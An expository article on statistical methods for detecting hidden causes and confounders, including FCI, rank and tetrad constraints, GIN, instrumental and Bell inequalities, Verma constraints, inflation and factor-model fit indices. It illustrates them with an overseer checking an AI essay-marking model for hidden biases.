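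In the essay example, the trio A, B, C puts an arrowhead at B, and the trio B, C, D puts one at C. The link between the two marks therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which is FCI's sign for a latent confounder, an unmeasured common cause of two variables. A plain line end means the variable at that end is a cause, and a circle means the data don't determine whether it is. The link from spelling mistakes to clarity has a circle at the spelling end, because a hidden common cause could explain that link too.

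FCI has two gaps that matter to an overseer. The first is that it relies on independences among the measured variables. Four marks that all reflect the quality of an essay have none, so FCI leaves every pair linked. Dai and colleagues point out that its output would be the same if the marks all affected one another and there were no hidden variable.

The other gap appears when a measured property affects a mark and also shares a hidden cause with it. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that a correct FCI output then shows an ordinary arrow, never a double-headed one. If the model rewards headings, and essay length is unmeasured but raises both the number of headings and the mark, FCI would at best report that headings affect the mark.

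### Counting the bottlenecks between two groups

The tetrad constraint detects a hidden variable that FCI can't. It is the simplest case of a theorem about rank that Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma proved for linear models in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (2008). The rank of a table of numbers is the largest number of rows you can pick without any of them being a weighted sum of the others.

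Take three marks with loadings on quality of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another three with loadings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlations between the two groups are the products of the loadings:

| | Originality (0.6) | Style (0.5) | Grammar (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument (0.9) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Clarity (0.8) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The second row is eight ninths of the first, and the third is seven ninths of the first. Since both are multiples of the first row, the rank is 1. Any two rows and two columns therefore give a tetrad difference of zero, for example 0.54 × 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.48 = 0. If length also affects accuracy and originality with strength 0.4, the 0.42 becomes 0.58. The third row is then no longer a multiple of the first, and the rank rises to 2.

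The theorem explains where the rank comes from. A trek between two variables is a route by which they can come to covary: it starts at some variable and follows arrows down to each of the two. (The starting point can be one of the two itself.) Two sets of variables, C_P and C_Q, separate group P from group Q if every trek between the groups passes through C_P on its way down to P or through C_Q on its way down to Q. The variables in these sets can be hidden or observed. Then

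rank(Σ_PQ) = min(|C_P| + |C_Q|)

where Σ_PQ is the block of covariances between the groups, |C| is the number of variables in a set, and the minimum is over all pairs of sets that separate the groups. For some coincidental strengths of the arrows the rank can be lower, but never higher. In words, the rank is the size of the narrowest bottleneck through which all the shared variation has to pass. In the table, everything passes through quality. With the length bias, it passes through quality and length.

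Independence tests can also be stated in terms of rank. For normally distributed variables, P and Q are independent given a set C exactly when the matrix of covariances between two groups, P with C and Q with C, has rank equal to the number of variables in C. An independence test can therefore detect a bottleneck made up of measured variables, while a rank test can also detect an unmeasured one.

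However, the rank does not always equal the number of hidden variables. An arrow from accuracy to originality would also raise the rank of the table to 2. And a single hidden variable can count twice. Suppose it affects both groups, one of its causes also affects the first group, and another of its causes also affects the second. Then it belongs in both C_P and C_Q, and the rank is 2. Rank also doesn't capture all the information in the covariances. *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2018) gives diagrams that imply equations beyond those of trek separation.

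### Building a diagram from ranks

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, built an algorithm on the theorem, which they call rank-based latent causal discovery, or RLCD. Unlike FCI, it draws the hidden variables into the diagram, and it lets them affect one another, affect observed variables and respond to observed variables. It has three phases:

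1. It links every two observed variables and cuts the links that independence tests rule out, as FCI does, but using ranks for the tests. Only groups that remain densely linked can contain hidden variables, and these go on to the next phase.
2. It looks for pairs of variables whose covariances with the remaining variables have rank 1, and gives each such pair a hidden parent unless a known variable can play that role. From then on it treats the parent as a variable, with the children standing in for it, so it can find hidden causes of hidden causes. When it finds no more, it looks for threes with rank 2, and so on, going back to pairs after each discovery. A separate check guards against low ranks that come from colliders.
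3. It removes each discovered group in turn and searches again, in case one large group should have been several small ones.

RLCD finds the right diagram, except for some differences that don't affect the ranks, if it has unlimited data, relationships are linear, there are no causal loops, and faithfulness holds for ranks. A hidden variable that acts alone must also have at least two pure children, meaning variables that it affects and that have no other direct cause, plus at least two more neighbours. A pair of hidden variables that always act together needs three of each. No hidden variable can be part of a triangle of linked variables, and there are also restrictions on colliders.

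The essay example with a length bias doesn't meet these conditions. Length affects only two marks, and quality affects both, so length has no pure child. Two marks are also too few for length and quality to count as a pair. Again, the data can't distinguish the length bias from a direct arrow between the two marks, so an overseer would do better to collect more marks that length might affect than to look for a better search algorithm.

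In simulations, Dong and colleagues scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the true links and reports few false ones. On their most general type of diagram, RLCD scored 0.66 with 2,000 cases and 0.80 with 10,000. With 10,000 cases, the next best method scored 0.45 and FCI scored 0.28. Part of FCI's gap arises because it doesn't draw hidden variables, but it also did worse on links between observed variables alone, scoring 0.32 to RLCD's 0.78.

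### Using noise that isn't normal

In *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020) use information in the data that covariances don't capture. Their generalized independent noise (GIN) condition concerns two groups of observed variables, Y and Z. The analyst finds a weighted sum of the variables in Y that is uncorrelated with every variable in Z. GIN holds if the sum is also fully independent of Z.

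Suppose quality is the only hidden cause. Let Y be the marks for argument and clarity, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on quality, and let Z be the mark for style. The combination 0.8 × argument − 0.9 × clarity is uncorrelated with style, because each term contains 0.72 × quality, which cancels. The remaining variation is specific to the argument and clarity marks and is independent of style, so GIN holds.

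Now let Y be argument and accuracy and let Z be originality, with length again affecting accuracy and originality. The weighted sum of argument and accuracy that is uncorrelated with originality is 0.58 × argument − 0.54 × accuracy. It contains 0.144 times quality minus 0.216 times length, while originality contains 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times length. Their covariance is 0.144 × 0.6 − 0.216 × 0.4 = 0, but both still depend on quality and length. A theorem by Darmois and Skitovich shows that two such sums can be independent only if every variable they share has a normal distribution. So if quality or length isn't normal, a sensitive enough test will find that the sum and originality are related, and GIN fails. GIN can therefore reveal the problem using three marks, whereas a tetrad needs four.

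GIN can also show which of two hidden variables affects the other. Suppose L₁ affects L₂, marks 1 and 2 reflect L₁, and marks 3 and 4 reflect L₂. A weighted sum of marks 1 and 3 can cancel L₁ completely, leaving only noise that mark 2 doesn't contain, so the sum is independent of mark 2. But any weighted sum of marks 1 and 3 that is uncorrelated with mark 4 still depends on it, because the sum and mark 4 both contain L₁ and the noise specific to L₂. GIN therefore holds when the sum is tested against mark 2 and fails against mark 4, which shows that L₁ affects L₂.

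The full algorithm first uses GIN to sort the observed variables into groups that share the same hidden causes. It then looks for the group whose hidden cause comes first in the causal order, accounts for its effects, and repeats this for the remaining groups. It assumes that relationships are linear and have no loops, that the noise isn't normally distributed, and that observed variables don't directly cause each other or the hidden ones. It also needs two pure indicators (observed variables that reflect a hidden one) for each hidden variable, whereas tetrad methods need three.

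In one simulation with four hidden variables and eight observed ones, the algorithm missed 13% of the hidden variables with 500 cases and 3% with 2,000, while FOFC, the tetrad method that searches for pure triples, missed at least 90%. Most of those hidden variables had too few indicators for FOFC. When each hidden variable had three indicators, the older tetrad procedure of Silva and colleagues missed 10% with 500 cases and GIN missed 20%, but neither missed any with 2,000. The simulated noise was also extremely far from normal. Ni warns that when noise is close to normal, a realistic sample may provide little information about direction, even if the assumptions hold exactly.

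### The same question in many schools

A single data set usually can't show whether a hidden cause contributes to the relation between two variables. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) presents a test for this that works when the data come from several places that differ from one another.

Suppose essays with headings get higher marks, and the overseer wants to know whether a hidden cause, such as length, contributes to this. The essays come from many schools, and two of the pupils, Ann and Ben, attend the same one. If there is no hidden common cause, once we know whether Ann used headings, Ben's headings can't help us predict Ann's mark. At most they are evidence that the school encourages headings, which affects Ann's mark only through her own headings. But if long essays have more headings and also get higher marks,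 Ben's headings are a sign that pupils at this school write long essays, which raises the mark we should expect for Ann even though we already know whether she used headings.

The constraint is that T_j is independent of Y_i given T_i, where T is the possible cause, Y is the outcome, and i and j are two cases from the same environment. We can also condition on known common causes. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, the constraint fails if and only if there is hidden confounding. Their result doesn't require linear relationships or several indicators of the hidden variable.

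The test relies on the assumptions that the same diagram applies everywhere, that faithfulness holds, that the outcome doesn't affect its supposed cause, and that the mechanisms vary independently from place to place. The last is the most doubtful. Schools that teach pupils to use headings might also ask for long essays, even if headings and length are unrelated within each school. The test would then indicate confounding when there is none within any school. The schools must also differ in how long the essays are or in how readily pupils use headings, since identical schools provide no more information than one.

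Each run of the test uses one pair of cases from every environment, so the effective sample size is the number of environments (schools), not the number of cases (essays). Repeating the test on new pairs and combining the results makes it more sensitive. In simulations without confounding, with 500 environments of 100 cases each, the false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%. A simpler test, which checks whether outcomes differ between environments once the supposed cause is fixed, raised more false alarms when the outcome's own mechanism varied more between environments.

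Karlsson and Krijthe also tried their test on records of American twin births, using states as environments and simulating the treatments and outcomes. It detected confounding more often when the confounding was strong, and less often when they adjusted for more of the known confounders. The test would lose sensitivity in the same way for an overseer who adjusts for a long set of concepts. But the overseer has an advantage over a doctor comparing hospitals, because the same AI model marks every school's essays, so its marking rule can't vary with the school's habits.

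### When selection looks like a hidden cause

Every method so far assumes that the cases are a fair sample, though FCI can allow for selection if we accept vaguer results. The multi-environment test needs a fair sample within each environment. Dai and colleagues show that selection can also mislead tetrad tests. They started with four mutually independent variables and kept only the cases in which a weighted sum of the four fell within a certain range. In those cases, all three tetrad equations held, as if one hidden variable had caused all four.

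Suppose, for instance, that four independent marks have standard normal distributions, and that a school passes on to the overseer only essays with one particular total. Any two marks then correlate at −1/3, and all three tetrad products equal 1/9. The minus signs rule out a single hidden cause, which can't make three marks all correlate negatively with one another. But if the school instead drops only the middle 55% of essays by total mark, any two marks correlate at about 0.2. The overseer couldn't distinguish that from a weak general factor using the correlations alone.

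Dai and colleagues extended the trek theorem to selected data. They add each selection rule to the diagram as a common effect of the variables it depends on, and put these new variables into both groups. They then find the narrowest bottleneck as before and subtract the number of rules. For four independent marks and one rule, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The result applies to linear models with normal noise if the rules depend on weighted sums.

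More complicated patterns can sometimes tell selection apart from hidden causes. For example, only a hidden cause can explain the pattern of spelling mistakes, marks and factual errors at the start of this section. Nobody yet has a complete account of which patterns distinguish the two.

In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden variables, the extended method recovered the relations among them with fewer errors than FCI and two other algorithms. But Dai and colleagues gave it more information, specifying which observed variables measured which hidden one. They gave the other algorithms only one measurement of each hidden variable, chosen at random.

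### How well do these methods work on real data?

Simulations overstate how well a method works when they satisfy its assumptions. Li and colleagues tested a recent method, the rank condition for curved relationships, which replaces covariances with derivatives of the log-density. They simulated measurements that followed five kinds of curve and used the condition to recover the causal links among the hidden variables. F1 averaged 0.974, against 0.442 for the best competitor and 0.213 for the tetrad procedure of Silva and colleagues. But each simulated measurement reflected a single hidden variable, unlike a mark that depends on both quality and length.

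On real data there is usually no known answer to score against, so researchers ask whether the result looks sensible:

- Li and colleagues chose 14 economic series that they had already sorted into four groups, such as interest rates and exchange rates, and recovered factors that matched the groups well.
- Dong and colleagues applied RLCD to nearly 20,000 people's answers to 50 personality questions. Most questions written for the same trait ended up together.
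- Xie and colleagues analysed 28 measurements of burnout and its possible causes among teachers. Several groups matched recognisable ideas such as classroom climate, and the causal order resembled an earlier researcher's conclusions. One group mixed self-esteem with emotional exhaustion.
- Dai and colleagues examined the World Values Survey in Canada, China and Germany and found signs that people who trust others are more likely to take part. In the personality data that Dong and colleagues had used, they found signs of selection on agreeableness.

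These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the methods can find omitted factors. The people who wrote the personality questions designed them to measure five traits, so recovering those traits doesn't show that a method would find one nobody had thought of. It is also easy to come up with an explanation for a plausible diagram. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correctly discovered hidden variable has only a position in the diagram and no name.

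A better test is to take data whose causal diagram is known, delete some variables, and see whether a method notices. Blöbaum and colleagues did this for FoundCause, a neural network with about 139 million parameters. They trained it on simulated data sets with known diagrams, so that it learned to go straight from a table of data to a diagram. Among other things, it estimates the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause. They compared it with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained network, by F1 on the pairs that each method flagged:

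| Data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated tasks like those used in training | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| 5 semi-synthetic networks, 15% of variables hidden, all with at least two effects | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 14 real and semi-synthetic data sets, a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

An F1 of 0.087 is very low. If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean that about one in eleven flagged pairs was truly confounded, and that the method found about one in eleven of the truly confounded pairs. FoundCause's F1 was also more than two thirds lower on the benchmarks than on the simulated tasks. Each of the three methods did best on four or five of the 14 benchmark data sets.

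Part of the difficulty comes from pairs in which one variable also affects the other, directly or indirectly. Without those pairs, FoundCause's score on the 14 data sets rises to 0.158. But an overseer can't exclude them, because a property that the model rewards and that is also correlated with something unmeasured is such a case.

FoundCause was much better at finding ordinary arrows between observed variables. Its average F1 was 0.531 on the same 14 data sets when nothing was deliberately hidden. FCI scored 0.463. When Blöbaum and colleagues removed the part that predicts hidden causes and retrained the network, its score for arrows rose to 0.571. They trained each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training the network to predict hidden causes helped it find observed ones.

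## Which tests work without assuming a form for the hidden variable?

The tetrad, rank and noise tests need assumptions about how a hidden variable acts, usually that its effects are linear. Independence tests need no such assumptions, but they don't help when a hidden variable leaves every pair of measurements related. Some other constraints hold even then, however the hidden variable behaves, because they follow only from which variables affect which.

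### A random edit to a prompt

Suppose an overseer suspects that the essay-marking model is more likely to pass essays with formal phrases such as "moreover" and "it follows that". The overseer adds such phrases to a random half of the essays before putting them in the model's prompt. Z is 1 for an edited essay and 0 for an unedited one. X is 1 if the essay that the model receives is well structured, and Y is 1 if the model passes it. The phrases may improve an essay's structure, which would be a fair reason for a better mark. The overseer wants to know whether they also affect the decision in some other way.

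Suppose 70% of the unedited essays are well structured and fail, and 60% of the edited essays are well structured and pass. In symbols, P(X=1, Y=0 | Z=0) = 0.7 and P(X=1, Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.6.

If the edit affects the decision only by changing X, then each essay has a fixed result when X is 1, with or without the edit. (If the model's decisions involve chance, we can count the random numbers it draws among the essay's hidden features.) Then at least 70% of essays would fail if well structured, and at least 60% would pass if well structured. Because the overseer chose the essays at random, these percentages apply to the edited and unedited essays alike. But no essay can belong to both groups, and the percentages add up to 130%. So the edit affected the decision in some way other than by changing X.

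Economists call Z an instrument if it affects Y only through X and is independent of the hidden causes of X and Y. Pearl proved that every instrument with discrete measurements satisfies the instrumental inequality. For each value x,

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

In words, fix a value of X. For each value of Y, find the version of the edit that makes this pair of values most common, and add up the resulting probabilities. The total can't exceed 1. (The order of the operations matters. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*, print a version with the maximum over x inside the sum and the maximum over z outside it, which no data could violate.)

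The size of the violation also gives a minimum for the edit's effect on the pass rate by a route other than X. Wang, Robins and Richardson (2016), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, explain that if X were held at 1 for every essay, the edit would raise the pass rate by at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1, or 30 percentage points. The inequality doesn't identify the other route. It could be length, vocabulary or, if the overseer measures structure badly, structure itself.

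### What the inequality misses

If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, their sum is 0.9 and the test passes, but the edit may still have a large effect that bypasses X. For example, the probabilities take these values if half the essays are well structured with or without the edit, and the phrases alone raise the pass rate of those essays from 0% to 80%.

The inequality can't rule out the possibility that the edit ruins the structure of some essays and improves that of others. The well-structured essays in the two groups would then be different kinds of essay, so their pass rates could differ even if the edit affected passing only through structure. An overseer may reasonably assume that adding "moreover" never ruins an essay's structure. Pearl gives tighter inequalities for this case. One requires well-structured essays that fail to be at least as common with the edit as without it. Here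 their share drops from 50% to 10% with the edit, so the tighter test raises an alarm.

A long concept set weakens the basic test further. X can stand for a combination of concepts, but the sum can exceed 1 only if a single combination covers more than half the essays, averaged over two versions of the edit. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and usually none will be that common. The overseer can avoid this problem by comparing only essays that had the same concept scores before the edit, since most of them may still match afterwards. But this splits the data into many small groups.

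Small samples are less of a problem for the basic test. Wang and colleagues turn each inequality into an ordinary comparison of two percentages. In the first illustration, 60% of edited essays are well structured and pass, while 30% of unedited essays are anything other than well structured and failing. The first percentage should not be higher than the second. When X, Y and Z each have two values, there are four such inequalities, but at most two can be at their limit together, so testing each at the 2.5% level keeps the overall false alarm rate within 5% in large samples. About 40 essays in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large.

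Wang and colleagues also applied the test to data on 3,010 young men, in which economists had used living near a college as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. The test rejected the instrument when they compared men with the same work experience, but not when they also matched on race and region. The second result is only weak evidence that the instrument is valid, because the matching created 819 subgroups with fewer than four men each on average. And since nobody had assigned the men's homes at random, the earlier rejection could mean either that living near a college affects wages directly or that a hidden cause, such as ambition, affects both where men live and what they earn.

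Continuous concept scores are a more serious obstacle. Pearl conjectured that if X is continuous, the instrument model rules out no data, and Gunsilius (2018) proved it in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*. In the first illustration, at least 30% of essays must be well structured with or without the edit, so the edit can't affect the decisions on those essays by changing X. With a continuous score, there may be no such essays, because the edit could shift every score slightly. The decision could then depend on those shifts in any way.

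The proof relies on wildly discontinuous relationships, and Gunsilius shows that assuming continuous ones makes the model testable again, at least in theory. Dividing the scores into high and low to make the model testable is risky, because an edit that raises a score from fairly high to very high could change the decision without changing the category. The edit would then appear to affect the decision by a route that bypasses X.

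### When no hidden variable will do

The overseer can explain a violation of the instrumental inequality by adding a route from the edit to the decision. In the experiments that led to the first inequalities of this kind, physics appears to rule out any such route.

Two copies of an AI model play a game in which they can't communicate. In each round, each copy receives one of two questions at random and answers yes or no. To win, their answers must match, unless both receive the second question, in which case their answers must differ. The copies can agree on any plan in advance and share any random numbers. But a plan that wins whenever at least one copy receives the first question must have both copies give the same answer to both questions. It then loses when both receive the second question, so no plan can win more than 75% of rounds on average.

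This limit is called a Bell inequality, after the physicist John Bell, who derived the first one in 1964. The shared plan is the hidden variable, and it is local, meaning that each answer depends only on the plan and the question asked at that location. Physicists usually write the limit in the form Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt (CHSH) gave it in 1969. If we score the answers as +1 and −1 and average their product for each pair of questions, the sum of the first three averages minus the fourth can't exceed 2.

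Measurements on pairs of entangled particles can reach 2√2, as Polson and colleagues explain, which corresponds to winning about 85% of rounds. In the school example, a failed constraint suggested adding a hidden cause, but that can't help here because the inequality already allows for every local hidden variable. Pearl describes the instrumental inequality as a variant of Bell's in which one of the two results may affect the other. AI models run on ordinary computers, so if two copies won 85% of rounds over a long game, the sensible conclusion would be that they had communicated or seen the questions in advance.

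### An equation that independence tests miss

Models with hidden variables can also imply equations among the measured variables that are not independences. The best-known example is the Verma constraint, which Thomas Verma and Pearl described in 1990. It arises in a diagram with arrows A → B → C → D and a hidden variable that affects both B and D.

Suppose A is whether a pupil received an essay template, B is whether the essay is well structured, C is whether the model gives it a high clarity mark, and D is whether the model passes it. The hidden variable is the pupil's ability, and half the pupils are able. Everyone with a template writes a well-structured essay, but without one only the able pupils do. Well-structured essays get a high clarity mark 80% of the time and other essays 20% of the time. The model passes every essay by an able pupil and no others, perhaps because it responds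 to able pupils' vocabulary.

Among essays with a high clarity mark, 80% pass without a template but only 50% pass with one. Without a template, a high clarity mark is evidence that the pupil is able, so this difference misleadingly suggests that templates affect the decision even among essays with the same mark.

The Verma constraint corrects for this. As *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* shows, the following quantity must be the same for every value of A:

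Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a)

The sum is the pass rate we would see if we set the clarity mark ourselves. Among essays with a high clarity mark and no template, all the well-structured ones pass and none of the others do. Half of all essays without a template are well structured, so the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a template, every essay is well structured and half of those with a high clarity mark pass, so the sum is again 0.5. If templates also affected the decision directly, the two sums could differ. An algorithm that uses only independence tests can't distinguish the diagrams with and without this direct effect, because both imply the same independence: template use and the clarity mark are unrelated once structure is fixed.

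Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, use the constraint to test whether a measured variable carries the whole effect of a cause. In their example, smoking causes heart disease through high blood pressure, and hidden factors may affect both smoking and heart disease. The assumption that blood pressure carries the whole effect is untestable with only these three measurements. A fourth variable, such as a history of high blood pressure, can serve as A and provide a Verma constraint. If the constraint holds, and assuming a form of faithfulness, they conclude that smoking has no direct effect on heart disease and that no hidden cause links blood pressure to smoking or heart disease.

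### Listing every constraint

The algorithm of Sachs and colleagues, which lists all of a diagram's constraints, starts from the ways each variable can respond to its causes. In the prompt example, an essay's structure can respond to the edit in four ways: it can be good regardless, bad regardless, better with the edit or worse with it. The decision can also respond to structure in four ways, which makes 16 types of essay. A hidden variable can be anything, but it affects the data only through how common each type is. The possible data are therefore weighted averages of 16 known patterns. These averages fill a solid with flat faces, and each face corresponds to an inequality. Standard software can find the faces from the patterns.

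For this diagram, the software finds Pearl's four inequalities and eight others that only require probabilities not to be negative. If the data satisfy all of them, some hidden variable makes the diagram fit the data, so no other test of the same probabilities could reject the diagram. With three versions of the edit, Pearl's formula gives 12 inequalities, but the complete list has 36.

The lists of inequalities get long quickly. When X, Y and Z have three values each, there are 1,368 inequalities. A Bell experiment with three parties has 53,792, which took about 19 minutes to find on a laptop. The number of types grows much faster as a variable gains direct causes. A yes-or-no decision can respond to five yes-or-no concepts in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different ways, and to ten in 2¹⁰²⁴. So the method suits a question about one or two concepts better than an overseer's full list of concepts.

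Measurements must be categorical, with two exceptions. The analyst can group the values of a continuous outcome if it affects nothing else in the diagram, and can handle a continuous instrument by choosing a few of its values. If a linked group of variables has several hidden common causes, the analyst can merge those causes into one, which gives valid constraints but may miss some.

### Copying the hidden causes

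Merging hidden causes fails for the causal structure physicists call the triangle. Suppose the model gives each essay a pass or fail for argument, clarity and accuracy, and that three independent hidden causes each affect a different pair of these marks, with nothing affecting all three. Merging the causes would produce a single cause of all three marks, which could explain any data.

*The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Wolfe, Spekkens and Fritz, 2018) introduced a method that can test this diagram. Suppose half the essays pass on all three marks and half fail on all three. The method adds a hypothetical second argument mark, produced in the same way as the first. This mark shares the same hidden cause with accuracy, but an independent copy replaces the cause that the first shared with clarity. The second argument mark is related to accuracy just as the first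 was, so it always agrees with accuracy. Accuracy always agrees with clarity, so the second argument mark must always agree with clarity too. But those two share no cause, so they should agree only half the time. The triangle therefore can't explain the data, and either something affects all three marks or the marks affect one another.

More copies of each hidden cause make the test more sensitive. Suppose a fraction v of essays get three identical marks and the rest get three independent coin tosses. With two copies, inflation rules out the triangle only if v is above about 0.464, although a different proof rules it out for any v above 0.414. Navascués and Wolfe (2017) proved in *The Inflation Technique Completely Solves the Causal Compatibility Problem* that with enough copies, inflation detects any data that a diagram can't produce.

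The test may need too many copies of each cause to be practical. For three pass-or-fail marks, two copies of each cause require a calculation with 2¹², or 4,096, unknown probabilities. Three copies require 134 million and four require 281 trillion, which Navascués and Wolfe consider unrealistic without shortcuts. In *The Elegant Joint Measurement is Non-Classical in the Triangle Network*, Gitton and Renner (2025) found shortcuts for highly symmetrical data and used them to prove that ordinary hidden causes in a triangle can't produce one particular quantum distribution, which has three measurements with four possible values each. Physicists had conjectured this eight years earlier.

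## What does misfit in a psychological test reveal?

Inflation and the instrumental inequality allow the hidden variable to take any form. Psychologists who write tests usually make stronger assumptions. They choose a specific model of how a hidden trait produces answers, fit it to people's answers, and measure how far the answers depart from it. This departure, called misfit, can show that a test measures a trait its makers did not intend.

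Suppose a test meant to measure mathematical ability has six questions, and the last two are word problems. Children who read badly may fail those two even if they are good at mathematics. Sabel, Holling and Doebler (2026), in *Projection of multidimensional count data IRT models and their empirical indistinguishability*, give reading as an example of a second trait that can affect a test meant to measure only one.

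### Two models of a test

If each question earns a mark on a scale, the test maker can use the factor model. It extends Spearman's one-factor model to K hidden traits:

Xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + … + λᵢ_K F_K + eᵢ

In confirmatory factor analysis, the test maker decides in advance which loadings are zero. Here there is one factor, mathematics, and six loadings to estimate. The loadings predict the correlation between every two questions, and a computer looks for the values that make the observed data most probable. (Tetrad tests check the same model without estimating the loadings.)

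If each answer is simply right or wrong, psychologists use item response theory. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, give the formula of the widely used two-parameter model. A person with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

P(Xⱼ = 1 | θ) = exp(dⱼ + aⱼθ) / (1 + exp(dⱼ + aⱼθ))

The parameter dⱼ is higher for easier questions, and the discrimination, aⱼ, corresponds to a loading in a factor model. When d = 0, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of success, and a person one standard deviation above average has a 73% chance if a = 1 and an 88% chance if a = 2. Chen and colleagues show that splitting the continuous marks of a factor model at a threshold gives an item response model, with a normal curve in place of the exponential one.

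Both models normally assume that answers are conditionally independent given the modelled traits, which psychologists call local independence. An unintended trait that affects answers to several questions violates this assumption.

### Measuring the misfit of the whole model

Suppose every question in the mathematics test loads 0.7 on mathematics, and the two word problems also load 0.4 on reading, which is uncorrelated with mathematics. Any two questions then correlate at 0.49, except the two word problems, which correlate at 0.65.

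The best one-factor model for these correlations has loadings of about 0.68 on the four ordinary questions and 0.76 on the word problems. It predicts a correlation of 0.57 between the word problems, which leaves only 0.08 of the extra 0.16 unexplained. The estimated factor is a blend of mathematics and reading, which hides part of the problem.

The chi-square statistic measures the total discrepancy between the observed and predicted covariances. Six questions have 21 variances and covariances, and the model estimates 12 numbers, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom (df). If the model is right, chi-square averages about 9 and exceeds 16.9 5% of the time. In the example, it averages about 15 with 100 children and 41 with 500.

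Since no model is exactly right, a large enough sample will always lead to rejection. Researchers therefore also use fit indices, which try to measure how large the misfit is. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, give the formulas for the common ones. For N people, the root mean square error of approximation is

RMSEA = √( max[(χ² − df) / ((N − 1)df), 0] )

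The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which all the questions are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ₀² − df₀, χ² − df, 0)

where χ₀² and df₀ belong to the baseline. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between an observed correlation and the predicted one. A perfect model has an RMSEA and SRMR of 0 and a CFI of 1.

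Most researchers compare these indices with cutoffs that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler proposed in 1999. The table applies those cutoffs to the mathematics test, assuming a very large sample. The last column shows the results if the loadings on mathematics are 0.4 instead of 0.7 and the effect of reading is unchanged.

| Index | Cutoff for good fit | Mathematics loadings of 0.7 | Mathematics loadings of 0.4 |
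|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | at most 0.06 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

A test maker who relied on RMSEA would notice the reading trait only in the test with strong loadings. With CFI, they would notice it only in the test with weak loadings, and with SRMR they would not notice it in either test.

### The dispute over cutoffs

Hu and Bentler derived their cutoffs from simulations of models with three factors and 15 questions. They warned against applying the cutoffs everywhere, but researchers mostly ignored the warning. To test how much this matters, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated about six million data sets in 6,048 scenarios, varying the number of questions, the answer options, the loadings, the sample size, the estimation method and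 the kind of error in the model.

They then worked out which cutoff would reject a correct model only 5% of the time. For a one-factor model with six questions and 200 people, the right cutoff for CFI was 0.813 when the loadings were 0.4, but 0.979 when they were 0.8. Someone who used 0.95 for both would reject far too many correct models when the loadings were 0.4.

Groskurth and colleagues found a more worrying result when they fitted two-factor models that wrongly set all cross-loadings to zero. A cross-loading is a question's loading on a factor other than its main one. When the factors were correlated, the indices tended to improve as the models ignored more cross-loadings. The models made up for the missing loadings by overestimating the correlation between the factors. Its true value was 0.30, but the median estimate rose to 0.46 when 17% of the questions had an ignored cross-loading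 and to 0.54 when 33% did.

Ximénez, Revuelta and Castañeda (2022), in *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?*, found a similar problem. A bifactor model has a general factor that affects every question and group factors that each affect only some of them. Their model had 12 questions, three group factors and three cross-loadings. They simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 160 conditions, with cross-loadings from 0.05 to 0.40. They then fitted models with and without the cross-loadings.

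CFI met the usual cutoff for adequate fit in every condition, even when the model left out cross-loadings of 0.40. RMSEA clearly exceeded its cutoff only when the omitted cross-loadings were 0.30 or more and the group factors were strong. Again, the general factor absorbed much of what the model had left out.

One index did better. It divides an unbiased version of SRMR by the average share of each question's variance that the factors explain, and a result above 0.05 counts as a warning. The index detected most of the faulty models, but it also rejected correct ones when the sample was 100 people and the group factors were weak.

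Researchers can also calculate new cutoffs for each study instead of using fixed ones. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, propose simulating many data sets from the model under test and many from an alternative model with a flaw that the researcher would not want to miss. The researcher fits the model under test to all of them, then calculates what share of the flawed cases and what share of the correct ones would be rejected at each possible cutoff for each index. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for an index that separates the two kinds of data perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. The analysis shows which index to trust in a particular study and where to put the cutoff.

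But the researcher has to specify the alternative model. A cutoff that is good at detecting a reading trait in two questions might be poor at detecting a weaker trait in five. This is a problem for an overseer worried about a factor nobody has thought of, although simulating several kinds of omitted factor should help.

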